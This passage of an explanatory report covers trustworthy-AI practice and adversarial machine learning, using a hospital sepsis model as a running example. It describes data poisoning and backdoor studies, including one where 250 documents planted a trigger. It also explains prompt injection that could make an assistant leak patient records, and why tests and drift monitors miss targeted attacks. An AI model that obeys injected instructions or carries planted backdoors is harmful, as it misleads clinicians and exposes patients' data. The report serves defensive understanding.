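*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that medicine can impose standards on doctors because they belong to a defined profession, whereas AI has no equivalent group. The AI Act instead places duties on organisations according to their role, such as provider or deployer, and sets fines for those that break them. This creates much more accountability than existed in 2019, but still less than in medicine, because the Act creates no fiduciary duty to patients and no board can withdraw an engineer's licence for ignoring a failed test.

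Responsibility also becomes harder to trace when several companies supply one system, and a company that wants to test a model for bias may not have the sensitive data it needs. Deng and colleagues expect this problem to grow as more companies build on other firms' generative models, which few of their 161 studies examined.

### Which stages receive attention

More than 100 of the papers Deng and colleagues reviewed describe tools and guidelines as too abstract for development work. In a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe, companies struggled to apply published guidelines, largely because these did not correspond to particular stages. Many tools check a model's outputs, but few help a team frame the problem or supervise the people who label its data.

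Two reviews have counted proposed methods by stage, with very different results. *Ethical Principles Application in the Development of AI Systems*, by Martins, Lana and Villela, mapped 102 studies from January 2019 to May 2024 that offered developers or designers a way to apply ethical principles. The review by Nirujan and colleagues, cited earlier, covered 44 studies, of which 29 came from 2,590 database records, 11 from following citations and four from recent conferences. Both reviews can count one study at several stages. The figures for the second review add up its counts for five types of method.

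| Stage | Martins and colleagues (102 studies) | Nirujan and colleagues (44 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 99 | 22 |
| Data | 86 | Collection 11; cleaning 9; labelling 1 |
| Training and evaluation | Building 20; testing 17 | Feature engineering 4; training 23; evaluation 22 |
| Release | 12 | 34 |
| Monitoring | 66 | 30 |

Release has the most studies in Nirujan and colleagues' review and the fewest in Martins and colleagues'. Much of the difference probably comes from the searches. Nirujan and colleagues looked only for papers that mentioned monitoring, auditing, logging or something similar, which favours work on systems already in use. Martins and colleagues searched for ethics together with software or algorithm development, and found mostly concepts and procedures. Of their 102 studies, 84 offered aids such as frameworks and checklists, and none were classified as code. It is easier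 to claim that a general checklist is relevant to design than to specify how a release check should run.

Both reviews found little work on human control, and their agreement is more convincing because their searches were so different. Only 16 of the studies in the first review addressed autonomy, compared with 61 on justice and 60 on explicability, which combines transparency and accountability. Nirujan and colleagues found that many studies mention human review, but fewer explain who is responsible for it or how it fits into daily work.

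Deng and colleagues also found this shortage of work on labelling, which is a concern for the sepsis model. Its developer could choose from many published methods for monitoring alerts, but would find far fewer for checking the labels those monitors rely on.

Most of the practitioners surveyed by Baldassarre and colleagues applied the principles while collecting and preparing data or building the model. Very few did so at release, perhaps because 19 of the 34 said that no more than 30 per cent of their AI projects reached production. They rated a tool to monitor a model after release as the most useful help for fixing problems. They looked for problems least often by creating malicious inputs, so a team could do a lot of work on trustworthiness without learning how its model behaves under attack.

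### How reliable the stage counts are

The choice of studies was itself uncertain in the review by Nirujan and colleagues. Two reviewers screened the records separately, and the team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The reviewers' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.43 on titles and abstracts and 0.28 on full texts. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

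If the two reviewers had each independently chosen 29 of the 455 full texts, they would have agreed on about 88 per cent of the papers by chance, because both would have rejected nearly all of them. A kappa of 0.28 would mean that they agreed on about 91 per cent of the papers but had only nine or ten of their 29 choices in common.

The reviewers settled their disagreements by discussion, so they put more thought into the final list than their first scores suggest. Another team using the same criteria could still have chosen a noticeably different set of studies. Differences in selection probably don't explain the gap between 34 studies at release and one at labelling, but the difference between 34 and 30 means little.

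### Proposed methods and proven ones

Mittelstadt asked for proven methods, but most of the new ones remain largely unproven. Nirujan and colleagues found many designs, prototypes and controlled tests, but few mechanisms with evidence of long use in production. Naveed and colleagues found much the same for monitoring methods. Martins and colleagues did not assess the quality of their 102 studies, so their counts may include methods that no one has shown to work.

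Researchers can check what practitioners say against the code in software repositories. Nirujan and colleagues describe a study of 85 open-source projects that used libraries for fairness, privacy or explainability. The developers mostly logged ordinary technical information, such as training metrics, and rarely recorded fairness results or privacy settings. An auditor may therefore find no record of a fairness library's results, even where a team has adopted one.

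A second study, of 53,925 open-source repositories, found that developers used simple experiment-tracking tools much more than tools for monitoring drift or checking a model after release. Experiment tracking helps an engineer the same day, while drift monitoring can require changes to the whole system and helps only if something goes wrong. Companies' private code may be different, especially in regulated industries, but the preference for tools with an immediate benefit fits what practitioners say about time pressure.

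One response is to build record-keeping into the tools that developers already use. For example, the DocML tool prompts them to document a model while they work in their coding notebook and links each note to the relevant code. This helps keep the documentation up to date as the model changes.

### Trust as a relationship

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) argue in *Beyond Abstract Compliance* that meeting legal, ethical and technical standards does not make a system trustworthy. They regard trust as a moral relationship in which people accept being vulnerable to others and expect honesty, respect and commitment in return. With AI, this relationship is with the people and institutions behind the system. Patients who have experienced discrimination at a hospital may therefore have good reason to distrust its sepsis model, even if the model passed every test.

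Their alternative draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that holds that people are formed by their relationships with others. The alternative has four principles: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and "design publicity", which means openly explaining how a system was designed and which values it reflects. In one scenario, a team develops AI to advise doctors on antibiotics. Patients, clinicians and pharmacists help set the system's goals, decide which data to use and define success, for example as fewer inappropriate prescriptions without delays to treatment. After release, a committee representing all these groups regularly reviews the system.

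Deng and colleagues found that developers typically involve users late, after settling the main features, and often only through intermediaries such as user researchers. Clinicians are expensive and short of time, and privacy rules can prevent developers from showing them the data.

The scenarios illustrate the approach but cannot show that it produces better systems. Patients who helped design the sepsis model might trust it and get on well with its developers even if it missed a third of their cases, and only a test would reveal this. Patients can help decide which errors matter most, but someone still has to measure those errors.

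### Has harm fallen?

More specialists, policies and toolkits are evidence of adoption, but interviews with practitioners are poorly suited to establishing whether these measures reduce harm. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator without changing its decisions or the risks. They cite Edelman's research on US anti-discrimination law, which prompted employers to create formal personnel procedures. Courts could treat these procedures as evidence of good faith even when employers' underlying practices had not changed.

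To show that harm fell, researchers would have to compare outcomes, such as missed sepsis cases or wrongly refused benefits, with and without the controls. A hospital's own incident count would be misleading. Once staff start reviewing patients with low risk scores, they will find missed cases that nobody had counted before, so better monitoring can make a model look worse.

A fairer test would introduce the controls at a group of hospitals in random order and have outside clinicians review patient charts in the same way before and after. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in recall from 80 to 85 per cent, the researchers would need about 900 sepsis cases with the controls and 900 without. If 3 per cent of visits involve sepsis, the test would need roughly 60,000 visits, and more in practice because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.

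Most developers could not run such a trial, but they could record how many of the problems they found were fixed, how long each fix took and whether the problem came back. Those figures would be a better guide to the risk to patients than the number of completed checklists, and would also show the kind of failure that half the practitioners in Baldassarre and colleagues' survey reported.

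## How can an attacker interfere at each stage?

Most of the tests described so far measure how often a system fails on the inputs it normally receives. An attacker can choose the inputs, or tamper with the training data, the model or the software around it, so a system can pass these tests and still be easy to break. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning.

### Average error and worst-case error

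Ordinary testing estimates a model's average error:

average error = E[loss(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

Here *x* is an input (such as a patient's measurements), *y* is the correct answer and *f*(*x*) is the model's answer. The loss measures how bad the model's answer is. In the simplest version, it is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the inputs the developer expects.

Against someone who can alter the input, a different quantity matters:

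worst-case error = E[max over *d* of loss(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*)]

*d* is a change to the input. For each input, "max" selects the most damaging change within a limit that the tester sets, such as no reading moving by more than 2 per cent. Leaving the input unchanged is always within the limit, so the worst-case error is never lower than the average error.

A model's worst-case error can be much higher than its average error. Suppose the sepsis model is wrong about 5 of 100 test patients, and some small change to the readings would flip its answer for another 60. Its average error is 5 per cent and its worst-case error is 65 per cent, but an ordinary accuracy test measures only the average error.

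The gap between the effects of deliberate and random errors tends to grow with the number of inputs. Suppose a score adds up 100 measurements, each multiplied by 0.1. If every measurement is off by 0.1 in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.1. An attacker who pushes every measurement in the harmful direction moves it by 1.0, ten times as far. With 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of an image, the attacker moves the score about 100 times as far as random errors typically would. Neural networks are more complicated than a sum, but this effect is one proposed explanation of why changes too small for a person to notice can fool them.

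The worst-case formula assumes that the attacker changes only the input, but someone who poisons the training data changes *f* itself. The limit on *d* is also an assumption about what the attacker can do. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, and what they can see and change. An extortionist might threaten to silence the hospital's alerts, and a contractor who cleans the records could alter them, though few people would gain from hiding one patient's sepsis.

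### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely applicable classification of these attacks. It groups them by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to stop a system from working (an availability attack), make it give wrong answers (integrity) or extract private information (privacy). Generative AI adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting round the developer's restrictions on a model's output.

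An attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where they know everything about the model, to "black-box", where they can at most send it inputs and see the answers. Black-box attacks are more realistic, but white-box tests give a better idea of the worst case.

The 2025 edition covers AI agents in half a page and describes research on their security as early-stage. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft of the next edition that focuses on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them. The draft uses "SI" (super intelligence) in place of "AI". NIST is accepting comments until 18 December, so the 2025 edition remains the latest final version.

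The table lists the main attacks by lifecycle stage. It has no row for design because attackers rarely act at that stage, but design decisions, such as whether a system will learn from its users, determine which attacks are possible later.

| Stage | Attack | What the attacker needs | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data poisoning | A way to add or alter training records | The model misses sepsis in certain patients |
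| Training and evaluation | Backdoor or tampered component | Control of a supplied model, a software library or the training process | Alerts stop whenever a chosen pattern appears |
| Release and use | Evasion | A way to alter inputs | One patient's score falls below the alert threshold |
| Release and use | Prompt injection | A way to put text in front of a language model | An assistant obeys instructions hidden in a referral letter |
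| Release and use | Model copying, or recovery of training data | Permission to send many queries | A stranger learns that a patient's record was in the training data |
| Monitoring | Poisoned feedback or stored documents | Influence over updates or reference material | The next version of the model learns the attacker's errors |

### Data: poisoning the training set

Some poisoning attacks make a model worse at everything. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers can usually detect these with standard measures such as precision and recall. Targeted poisoning is harder to spot because it changes the model's answers for only a few chosen cases. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. In some attacks the poisoned examples have correct labels, so checking the labels would not reveal them.

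Language models are especially exposed because developers train them on text from across the web. Publishers of training datasets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself. If the domain for a listed address has expired, an attacker can buy it and replace the page. If the publisher also supplies a hash of each page, the developer can detect the replacement.

### How many poisoned documents are enough?

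Earlier research generally assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. This would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in the largest experiment of its kind up to then. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

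The team trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Half of the models received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The rest, all in the two smaller sizes, received half or twice as many. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger phrase and normal text otherwise.

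Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. By the end of training with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the data would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same average length, 1,680 tokens. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not noticeably weaken the attack.

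The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other settings. In one, a backdoor made a partly trained model switch from English to German. The other was fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

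These results do not mean that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues assumed that the documents had already reached the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might need more examples. Developers train a new language model further to make it helpful and safe, and the researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of this training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

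### Poisoned medical text

An attacker may not need a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text, by replacing some of it with false medical articles. They then asked models trained on the altered text ordinary medical questions.

In one experiment, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 per cent) with about 2,000 articles on vaccines made a model more likely to give harmful answers. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores would have had no warning.

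The attack used more documents than the 250 in the study by Souly and colleagues, but the two tasks are different. A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so no clean text contradicts what the model learns about it, whereas many accurate texts contradict false claims about vaccines. The supplement to the study by Alber and colleagues shows that names of particular drugs are among the rarest medical terms in The Pile, while depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common. If accurate text makes false claims harder to plant, a rarely mentioned drug would be an easier target than a common disease.

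The models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial systems, and the attack was simulated. Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that checks a model's statements against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. It caught 91.9 per cent of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7 per cent. These figures imply a precision of about 80 per cent, so roughly one in five flagged passages was harmless. The method also depends on the database being correct and up to date.

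A later study, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, likewise found that fine-tuning on poisoned medical data did little harm to benchmark scores. But the poisoned data noticeably shifted the models' weights, which might offer a way to detect tampering. A hospital could check for this shift only if its supplier gave it the weights and a trustworthy earlier version to compare them with.

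### Training: tampered models and components

A malicious supplier can edit the model directly instead of tampering with its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers planted false biomedical facts in a language model by changing 1.1 per cent of its weights. They tested 1,025 such facts, and the model's performance on other biomedical tasks remained similar.

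A buyer cannot rely on further training to remove a backdoor from a model. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning by the buyer and additional safety training. They also describe an attack that exploits quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The attacker designs the model to behave well at full precision but harmfully once it is compressed. A hospital that tests the full model but installs the compressed one could therefore miss the harmful behaviour.

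Attackers can also target the code that trains a model. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which someone who controls the random choices made during training reduces the model's accuracy on chosen categories without changing the data.

The software and hardware a model runs on also have weak points. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, show how an attacker might combine several of them. In their example, a malicious prompt triggers a bug in a software library, which makes the computer repeatedly read certain memory cells. This disturbs neighbouring cells and changes some of the model weights stored there. The model then gives wrong answers, but a hash of its stored files would still match because nobody tampered with them or with its training.

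### Why tests and drift monitors miss targeted attacks

Suppose a backdoor's trigger occurs naturally in one of every 100,000 inputs, and the developer tests the model on 10,000. The chance that the test includes the trigger at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

The developer would need about 300,000 test inputs to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Even then, the backdoor would probably cause only a few errors, which would look like ordinary mistakes in a test of that size.

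An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs naturally, such as a pulse recorded to three decimal places when the hospital's monitors report whole numbers. Tests on real patients' records would then never reveal it, however large they were.

Testing every possible trigger is also impractical. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases, and checking them all at a million per second would take more than three million years. Tools that look for backdoors therefore have to narrow the search, for example by working backwards from the model's behaviour to a likely trigger.

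Measures of drift are no better at detecting a few targeted inputs. Suppose the hospital scores 10,000 patients in a month, and 25 per cent should have low scores, 50 per cent middle scores and 25 per cent high scores. An attacker alters the readings of five patients so that their scores fall from high to low. The shares become 25.05, 50 and 24.95 per cent, and the population stability index is only 0.000002, far below the usual alarm levels. Chance alone would typically produce an index about 100 times as large, so making the alarm more sensitive would not solve the problem.

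### Use: evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to get a wrong answer from a sound model trained on sound data. With full knowledge of the model, an attacker can calculate which changes to the input will affect the answer most. Without that knowledge, the attacker can send the model many slightly different inputs and learn from the answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and use the same attack on the real model, because different models often make the same mistakes.

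Researchers have carried out evasion attacks using physical objects, for instance by putting black and white stickers on road signs or printing patterned spectacle frames that fool face recognition. Attackers outside the laboratory tend to use simpler methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that US states used for unemployment benefits. People wore masks or showed images or videos of someone else.

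A study of a commercial detector for phishing websites found similar evidence. Of 4,600 web pages that the detector marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 as deliberate attempts to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical methods common in research. A developer who tests only tiny, calculated changes may therefore miss attacks that people actually attempt. The limit on *d* in the worst-case formula should reflect what an attacker could do to the input, including crude changes that a person would notice at once.

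### Use: prompt injection

The sepsis model takes numbers as input, so nobody can give it written instructions. But suppose the hospital adds a language-model assistant that summarises referral letters. Anyone who can send the hospital a letter could then include instructions for the assistant, such as to leave out a symptom or recommend a particular clinic.

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that a model will read. In a direct attack, the user writes the malicious prompt, often to get around a model's safety restrictions (a "jailbreak"). Both attacks work because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell them apart.

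Prompt injection became a recurring problem in working products during 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026). OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of software security risks, ranked it the top risk to language-model applications in 2025.

The harm depends on what the system can do. An assistant that only writes summaries can mislead a doctor, who may notice the error. An AI agent with access to email could forward patients' records to the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues describe demonstrations of this kind, and warn that a malicious email could also instruct an assistant to send copies of that email to everyone in the user's address book.

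### Use: copying the model and recovering its data

An attacker who can send a model many queries may be able to imitate it by training a second model on its answers. Attackers generally cannot recover all the exact weights of a large model through queries, but researchers have recovered one layer of the weights of commercial language models this way. A copy costs the developer sales and lets the attacker prepare evasion attacks without alerting anyone.

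Queries can also reveal training data. A model usually fits the records it trained on better than new ones, so an unusually confident answer about a person's record suggests that the record was in the training set. If everyone in that set had the same rare disease, knowing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers obtained email addresses from some models at rates above 8 per cent, although the models did not always match the address to the right person.

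Differential privacy limits how much an attacker can learn about any one record, but it does not prevent an attacker from copying the model, because it protects only the data. Limiting the number of queries slows both attacks, but a determined attacker can get around the limits, for example by using several accounts.

### Monitoring: poisoned feedback and stored documents

Retraining a model to keep up with drift gives attackers another chance to poison its data. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to produce offensive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to teach its spam filter to let malicious messages through. In a third case, someone submitted many similar samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that helps identify malicious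 files, and caused it to misclassify that family.

All three systems were already in use, and the attackers relied on their regular updates. Vassilev and colleagues describe a subtler version of this attack in industrial plants, where attack detectors retrain on sensor data to allow for gradual changes in the machinery. An attacker can feed in false readings during retraining so that the detector treats a later attack as normal. At the hospital, if the sepsis model retrained on alerts that nurses had dismissed, anyone who could enter false dismissals could train it to ignore real cases.

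An attacker can poison some systems without retraining the model. Many language-model products search a store of documents for relevant passages before they answer, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Researchers have shown that a single malicious document in the store can control the answers to certain questions. If the hospital's assistant retrieves treatment guidelines from a shared folder, an attacker who adds a false guideline could affect its answers the same day without changing the model's hash or test results.

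### Defences in 2026

Evasion has some of the best-studied defences. In adversarial training, the developer creates altered inputs and trains the model to answer them correctly. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and uses the model's most common answer, which makes it possible to prove, for some inputs, that no change below a certain size can alter the result. Formal verification seeks to prove properties of the model itself mathematically, but it requires too much computation for large models.

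Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and can make a model less fair, so the sepsis developer would have to measure recall for each patient group again afterwards. Many other defences have failed altogether. Vassilev and colleagues report that one research team got past ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and another defeated 13 published defences by designing an attack for each one. A supplier's claim that its model resists known attacks is therefore weak evidence unless skilled testers who knew how the defence worked also tried to break it.

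Defences against poisoning include removing suspicious records, searching for likely triggers and inspecting the finished model. Most work best when the trigger has a fixed form or the attacker has poisoned a large part of the data. One of the few defences with guarantees splits the training records into separate groups, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote, so each poisoned record can corrupt only one model. If 101 sepsis models vote 70 to 31 for an alert, an attacker with 19 poisoned records can at most narrow the vote to 51 to 50, and the alert still goes out.

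That guarantee is hard to extend to language models. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the developer would need at least 501 models that all agreed. Each would learn from about 0.2 per cent of the data and would be much weaker than a single model trained on everything.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) proves that, for any finite set of guardrails on a language model, some prompt will get past them, so filters and rules alone cannot protect the model completely. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a consistent and sufficiently powerful set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unproved. NIST, where Vassilev works, announced the result in June 2026 after *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it.

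The proof shows that such a prompt exists, but not how to find one, how long the search would take, or how much harm would follow. Adding a rule to block each newly discovered prompt makes the set of rules larger but still finite, so the theorem still applies. Vassilev therefore proposes making attacks not worth carrying out, through constant testing by red teams, regular updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

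Limiting the damage depends least on predicting the attacker's next prompt. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems assuming that a model will sometimes produce malicious output. The hospital could let its assistant read outside letters but give it no means to send messages or change patient records. A malicious letter then could not make the assistant email anyone's records, but it could still distort a summary, so doctors would need the original beside it. To recover from an attack, the hospital should keep a clean copy of the guidelines folder and an earlier version of the sepsis model, both stored where someone who broke into the live system could not alter them.

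## How well do trustworthy-AI frameworks cover attacks on AI systems?

NIST's framework and the EU expert group's assessment list (ALTAI) both mention data poisoning, so an organisation that follows either should at least learn that such attacks exist, but it may still not know what to do about them. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) audited three frameworks line by line for weaknesses of this kind. They concluded that NIST "fails to address 69.23 percent of identified risks". These risks are faults that the auditors found in the framework's own wording, so the figure is not the share of known attacks that the framework misses.

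### How the audit worked

The audit ran from May 2023 to May 2024 and covered version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ALTAI, and the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. Five researchers who did not write the paper read the documents separately and noted every "security concern". *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* defines a concern as a recommendation or policy that could compromise security if an organisation carried it out as written, for instance by exposing sensitive data. The team discarded findings on which the researchers could not agree.

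Madhavan and colleagues measured the researchers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but also works for more than two people:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha was 0.88 for NIST's framework, 0.84 for the UK toolkit and 0.90 for ALTAI, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the paper describes this calculation after saying that the team discarded disputed findings. If the team worked in that order, the figures overstate how well the researchers agreed on a first reading. High agreement also doesn't make the researchers right, since five people can agree that a phrase is vague without evidence that its vagueness has led to a breach.

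Four outside experts then checked a subset of the concerns, mainly those rated most serious. Each expert could confirm a concern from experience, call it plausible or reject it. A concern stood if at least three of the four accepted it. The survey took about 65 minutes on average, enough time for about 22 concerns at three minutes each.

After this check, the team excluded twelve concerns, ten because competent specialists could handle them safely. Such specialists might also be able to handle many of the remaining concerns safely. Vague instructions are most dangerous in organisations without specialists, which may also be the most likely to rely on a checklist.

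### What the auditors found

The audit produced 136 concerns, which the team sorted by root cause.

| Root cause | NIST | ALTAI | UK toolkit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-defined process: instructions needed for security are missing | 32 | 19 | 9 | 60 |
| Ambiguous specification: readers could interpret the wording differently | 20 | 5 | 8 | 33 |
| Data vulnerability: the advice could lead to a data breach | 16 | 4 | 11 | 31 |
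| Unenforceable control: nobody could enforce it as written | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| **Total** | **78** | **28** | **30** | **136** |

One table in the paper swaps the rows for NIST and ALTAI, giving NIST 28 concerns and ALTAI 78. The detailed results support the totals shown here.

About two-thirds of the concerns (93 of 136) are about under-defined processes or ambiguous specifications. For example, the auditors objected that NIST leaves "acceptable limits" undefined, so two developers could choose very different limits and both claim to follow the guidance. They also criticised the UK toolkit's requirement that information be "easily accessible and easy to understand", because it sets no benchmark for either.

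The second objection and much of the audit have little to do with attackers. Madhavan and colleagues illustrate their concerns with fifteen named examples. Only the Tay chatbot and research in which altered images got past content filters involve someone manipulating an AI system through what it learns or receives. The others include a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car, the UK's abandoned exam-grading algorithm and several ordinary data breaches.

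### What the metrics measure

The team gave each concern a probability from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and a severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic), and multiplied the two to get a risk score. It then calculated four metrics:

- **Risk Severity Index** = sum of all risk scores ÷ number of concerns
- **Root Cause Vulnerability Score** = sum of risk scores for one root cause ÷ sum of all risk scores
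- **Attack Vector Potential Index** = sum over root causes of (that cause's share of the concerns × its Root Cause Vulnerability Score)
- **Compliance-Security Gap Percentage** = concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns × 100

The Risk Severity Index is an average on a scale that goes up to 20, and it differs little between the frameworks, at 10.54 for NIST, 10.10 for the UK toolkit and 9.21 for ALTAI.

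Each framework's Root Cause Vulnerability Scores add up to 1, so their average depends only on how many root causes the auditors found. The average must be 0.25 for NIST and the UK toolkit, which have four root causes each, and 0.33 for ALTAI, which has three. Madhavan and colleagues report these averages and treat ALTAI's higher figure as evidence of weakness, but any framework with three root causes would get the same average regardless of the quality of its advice.

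The Attack Vector Potential Index is supposed to measure exposure to attack. In practice it measures how far the concerns cluster under one root cause. If each cause's share of the risk is close to its share of the concerns, the index is roughly the sum of the squared shares. For ALTAI this gives:

(19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² = 0.51

That matches the value in the paper, and the same sum gives the paper's values for NIST (0.29) and the UK toolkit (0.30). ALTAI scores worst because 19 of its 28 concerns have the same root cause. A framework with a single trivial concern would score 1, the worst possible result, while one with 400 catastrophic concerns spread evenly over four causes would score 0.25.

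### Where the 69 per cent comes from

The main figure is NIST's Compliance-Security Gap Percentage, the share of the auditors' concerns that they rated high or extremely high. A concern counts as "unaddressed" based on that rating alone, because the formula doesn't measure whether a framework deals with the risk.

The published percentages are also higher than the paper's own ratings imply.

| | NIST | ALTAI | UK toolkit |
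|---|---|---|---|
| All concerns | 78 | 28 | 30 |
| Rated high or extremely high in the detailed results | 49 (63%) | 17 (61%) | 19 (63%) |
| Published gap | 69.23% | 75.00% | 80.00% |
| Number of concerns the published gap implies | 54 | 21 | 24 |

The published figure for NIST confirms that its total is 78, because no whole number out of 28 gives 69.23 per cent.

Madhavan and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but a likely cause is that the paper has two rules for what counts as high. A concern that is "likely" and of moderate severity is high under the rule given with the formula but medium under the risk matrix in the appendix. The rules agree on every other combination that counts as high or extremely high. If the team used the matrix for its detailed results and the other rule for its percentages, five concerns with that combination for NIST, four for ALTAI and five for the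 UK toolkit would account for all three differences. Only the individual ratings could confirm this.

The frameworks are almost tied in the detailed results, but the UK toolkit is clearly the worst by the published percentages. Elsewhere the paper gives NIST's gap as 56.41 per cent, which would be 44 of 78 concerns. It also gives ALTAI a Root Cause Vulnerability Score of 8.50, although the formula cannot produce a number above 1. These two figures may be left over from an earlier calculation. Given these inconsistencies, the percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the frameworks.

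### A vague instruction is not a missing defence

A more basic problem is that the definition of a concern excludes omissions. An auditor can object only to advice that a framework gives, so a framework's total number of concerns does not rise if it never mentions prompt injection.

Longer documents also give auditors more to object to. Suppose one guide's only instruction to the hospital is to "keep the sepsis model secure", while another lists 40 checks on who can edit the training records, ten of them loosely worded. The audit might record one concern about the first guide and ten about the second, even though the second would do far more to prevent data poisoning. NIST's total may be high partly for this reason, because the paper's main comparison refers to the NIST Playbook, a companion document that suggests actions for each part of the framework.

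Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not account for concerns the auditors missed. They also assessed each framework in isolation, but most hospitals already have rules on passwords, access and backups. A vague line in ALTAI about protecting data may do little harm where those rules are strict.

A direct test of coverage would take a list of attacks, such as NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, and check whether the framework names each attack, recommends a control for it and explains how to test that control.

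### Are these frameworks supposed to be security guides?

The audit arguably judges the frameworks by the wrong standard. ALTAI is meant to promote trustworthy AI, and the UK toolkit is meant to help organisations protect people's data rights. Madhavan and colleagues accept this and do not claim that the frameworks fail at those purposes. NIST's framework includes security, but the agency's separate taxonomy describes attacks and defences in much more detail. A hospital that used both would have considerably more guidance than the audit suggests.

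Madhavan and colleagues reply that many organisations use the frameworks as security guides anyway and assume that compliance will protect them. Their four experts had applied ALTAI to their own AI systems and security measures. Security researchers also use NIST's framework this way. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) adapts it into a formula for scoring weaknesses in how models reason. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists it among AI security standards and frameworks, alongside guidance from OWASP. These examples show that the practice exists, but not how common it is.

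The audit itself overstates ALTAI's authority. Its appendix describes strict measures for non-compliance, including fines, whereas ALTAI is a voluntary self-assessment.

A framework written specifically for security would not necessarily be precise. Madhavan and colleagues adapted their method from an earlier audit by Stevens and colleagues, which found 148 issues in three digital security standards. The two audits' totals are only roughly comparable, since they depend on document length and the auditors' judgement. Still, they suggest that vagueness is common in standards generally, not just in those about ethics.

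Each framework could easily reduce the confusion over its purpose by listing the attacks it does not cover and citing a document that covers them.

### What practitioners think of existing standards

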